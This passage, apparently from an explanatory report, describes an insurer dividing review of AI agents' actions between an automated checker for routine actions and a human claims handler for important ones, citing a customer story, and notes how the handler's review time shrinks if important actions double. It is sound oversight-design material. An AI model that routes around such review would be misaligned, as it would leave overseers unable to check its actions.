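The insurer can use both kinds of review by having the checker review the 36 routine actions from each agent and the claims handler review the four important ones. In a customer story in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer similarly lets the checker review all his coding but reviews each action himself when the work affects other teams. If the number of important actions doubles and the insurer hires nobody, the claims handler will have two and a half minutes for each instead of five, and the insurer will have to show that she can still examine a refusal properly in that time.
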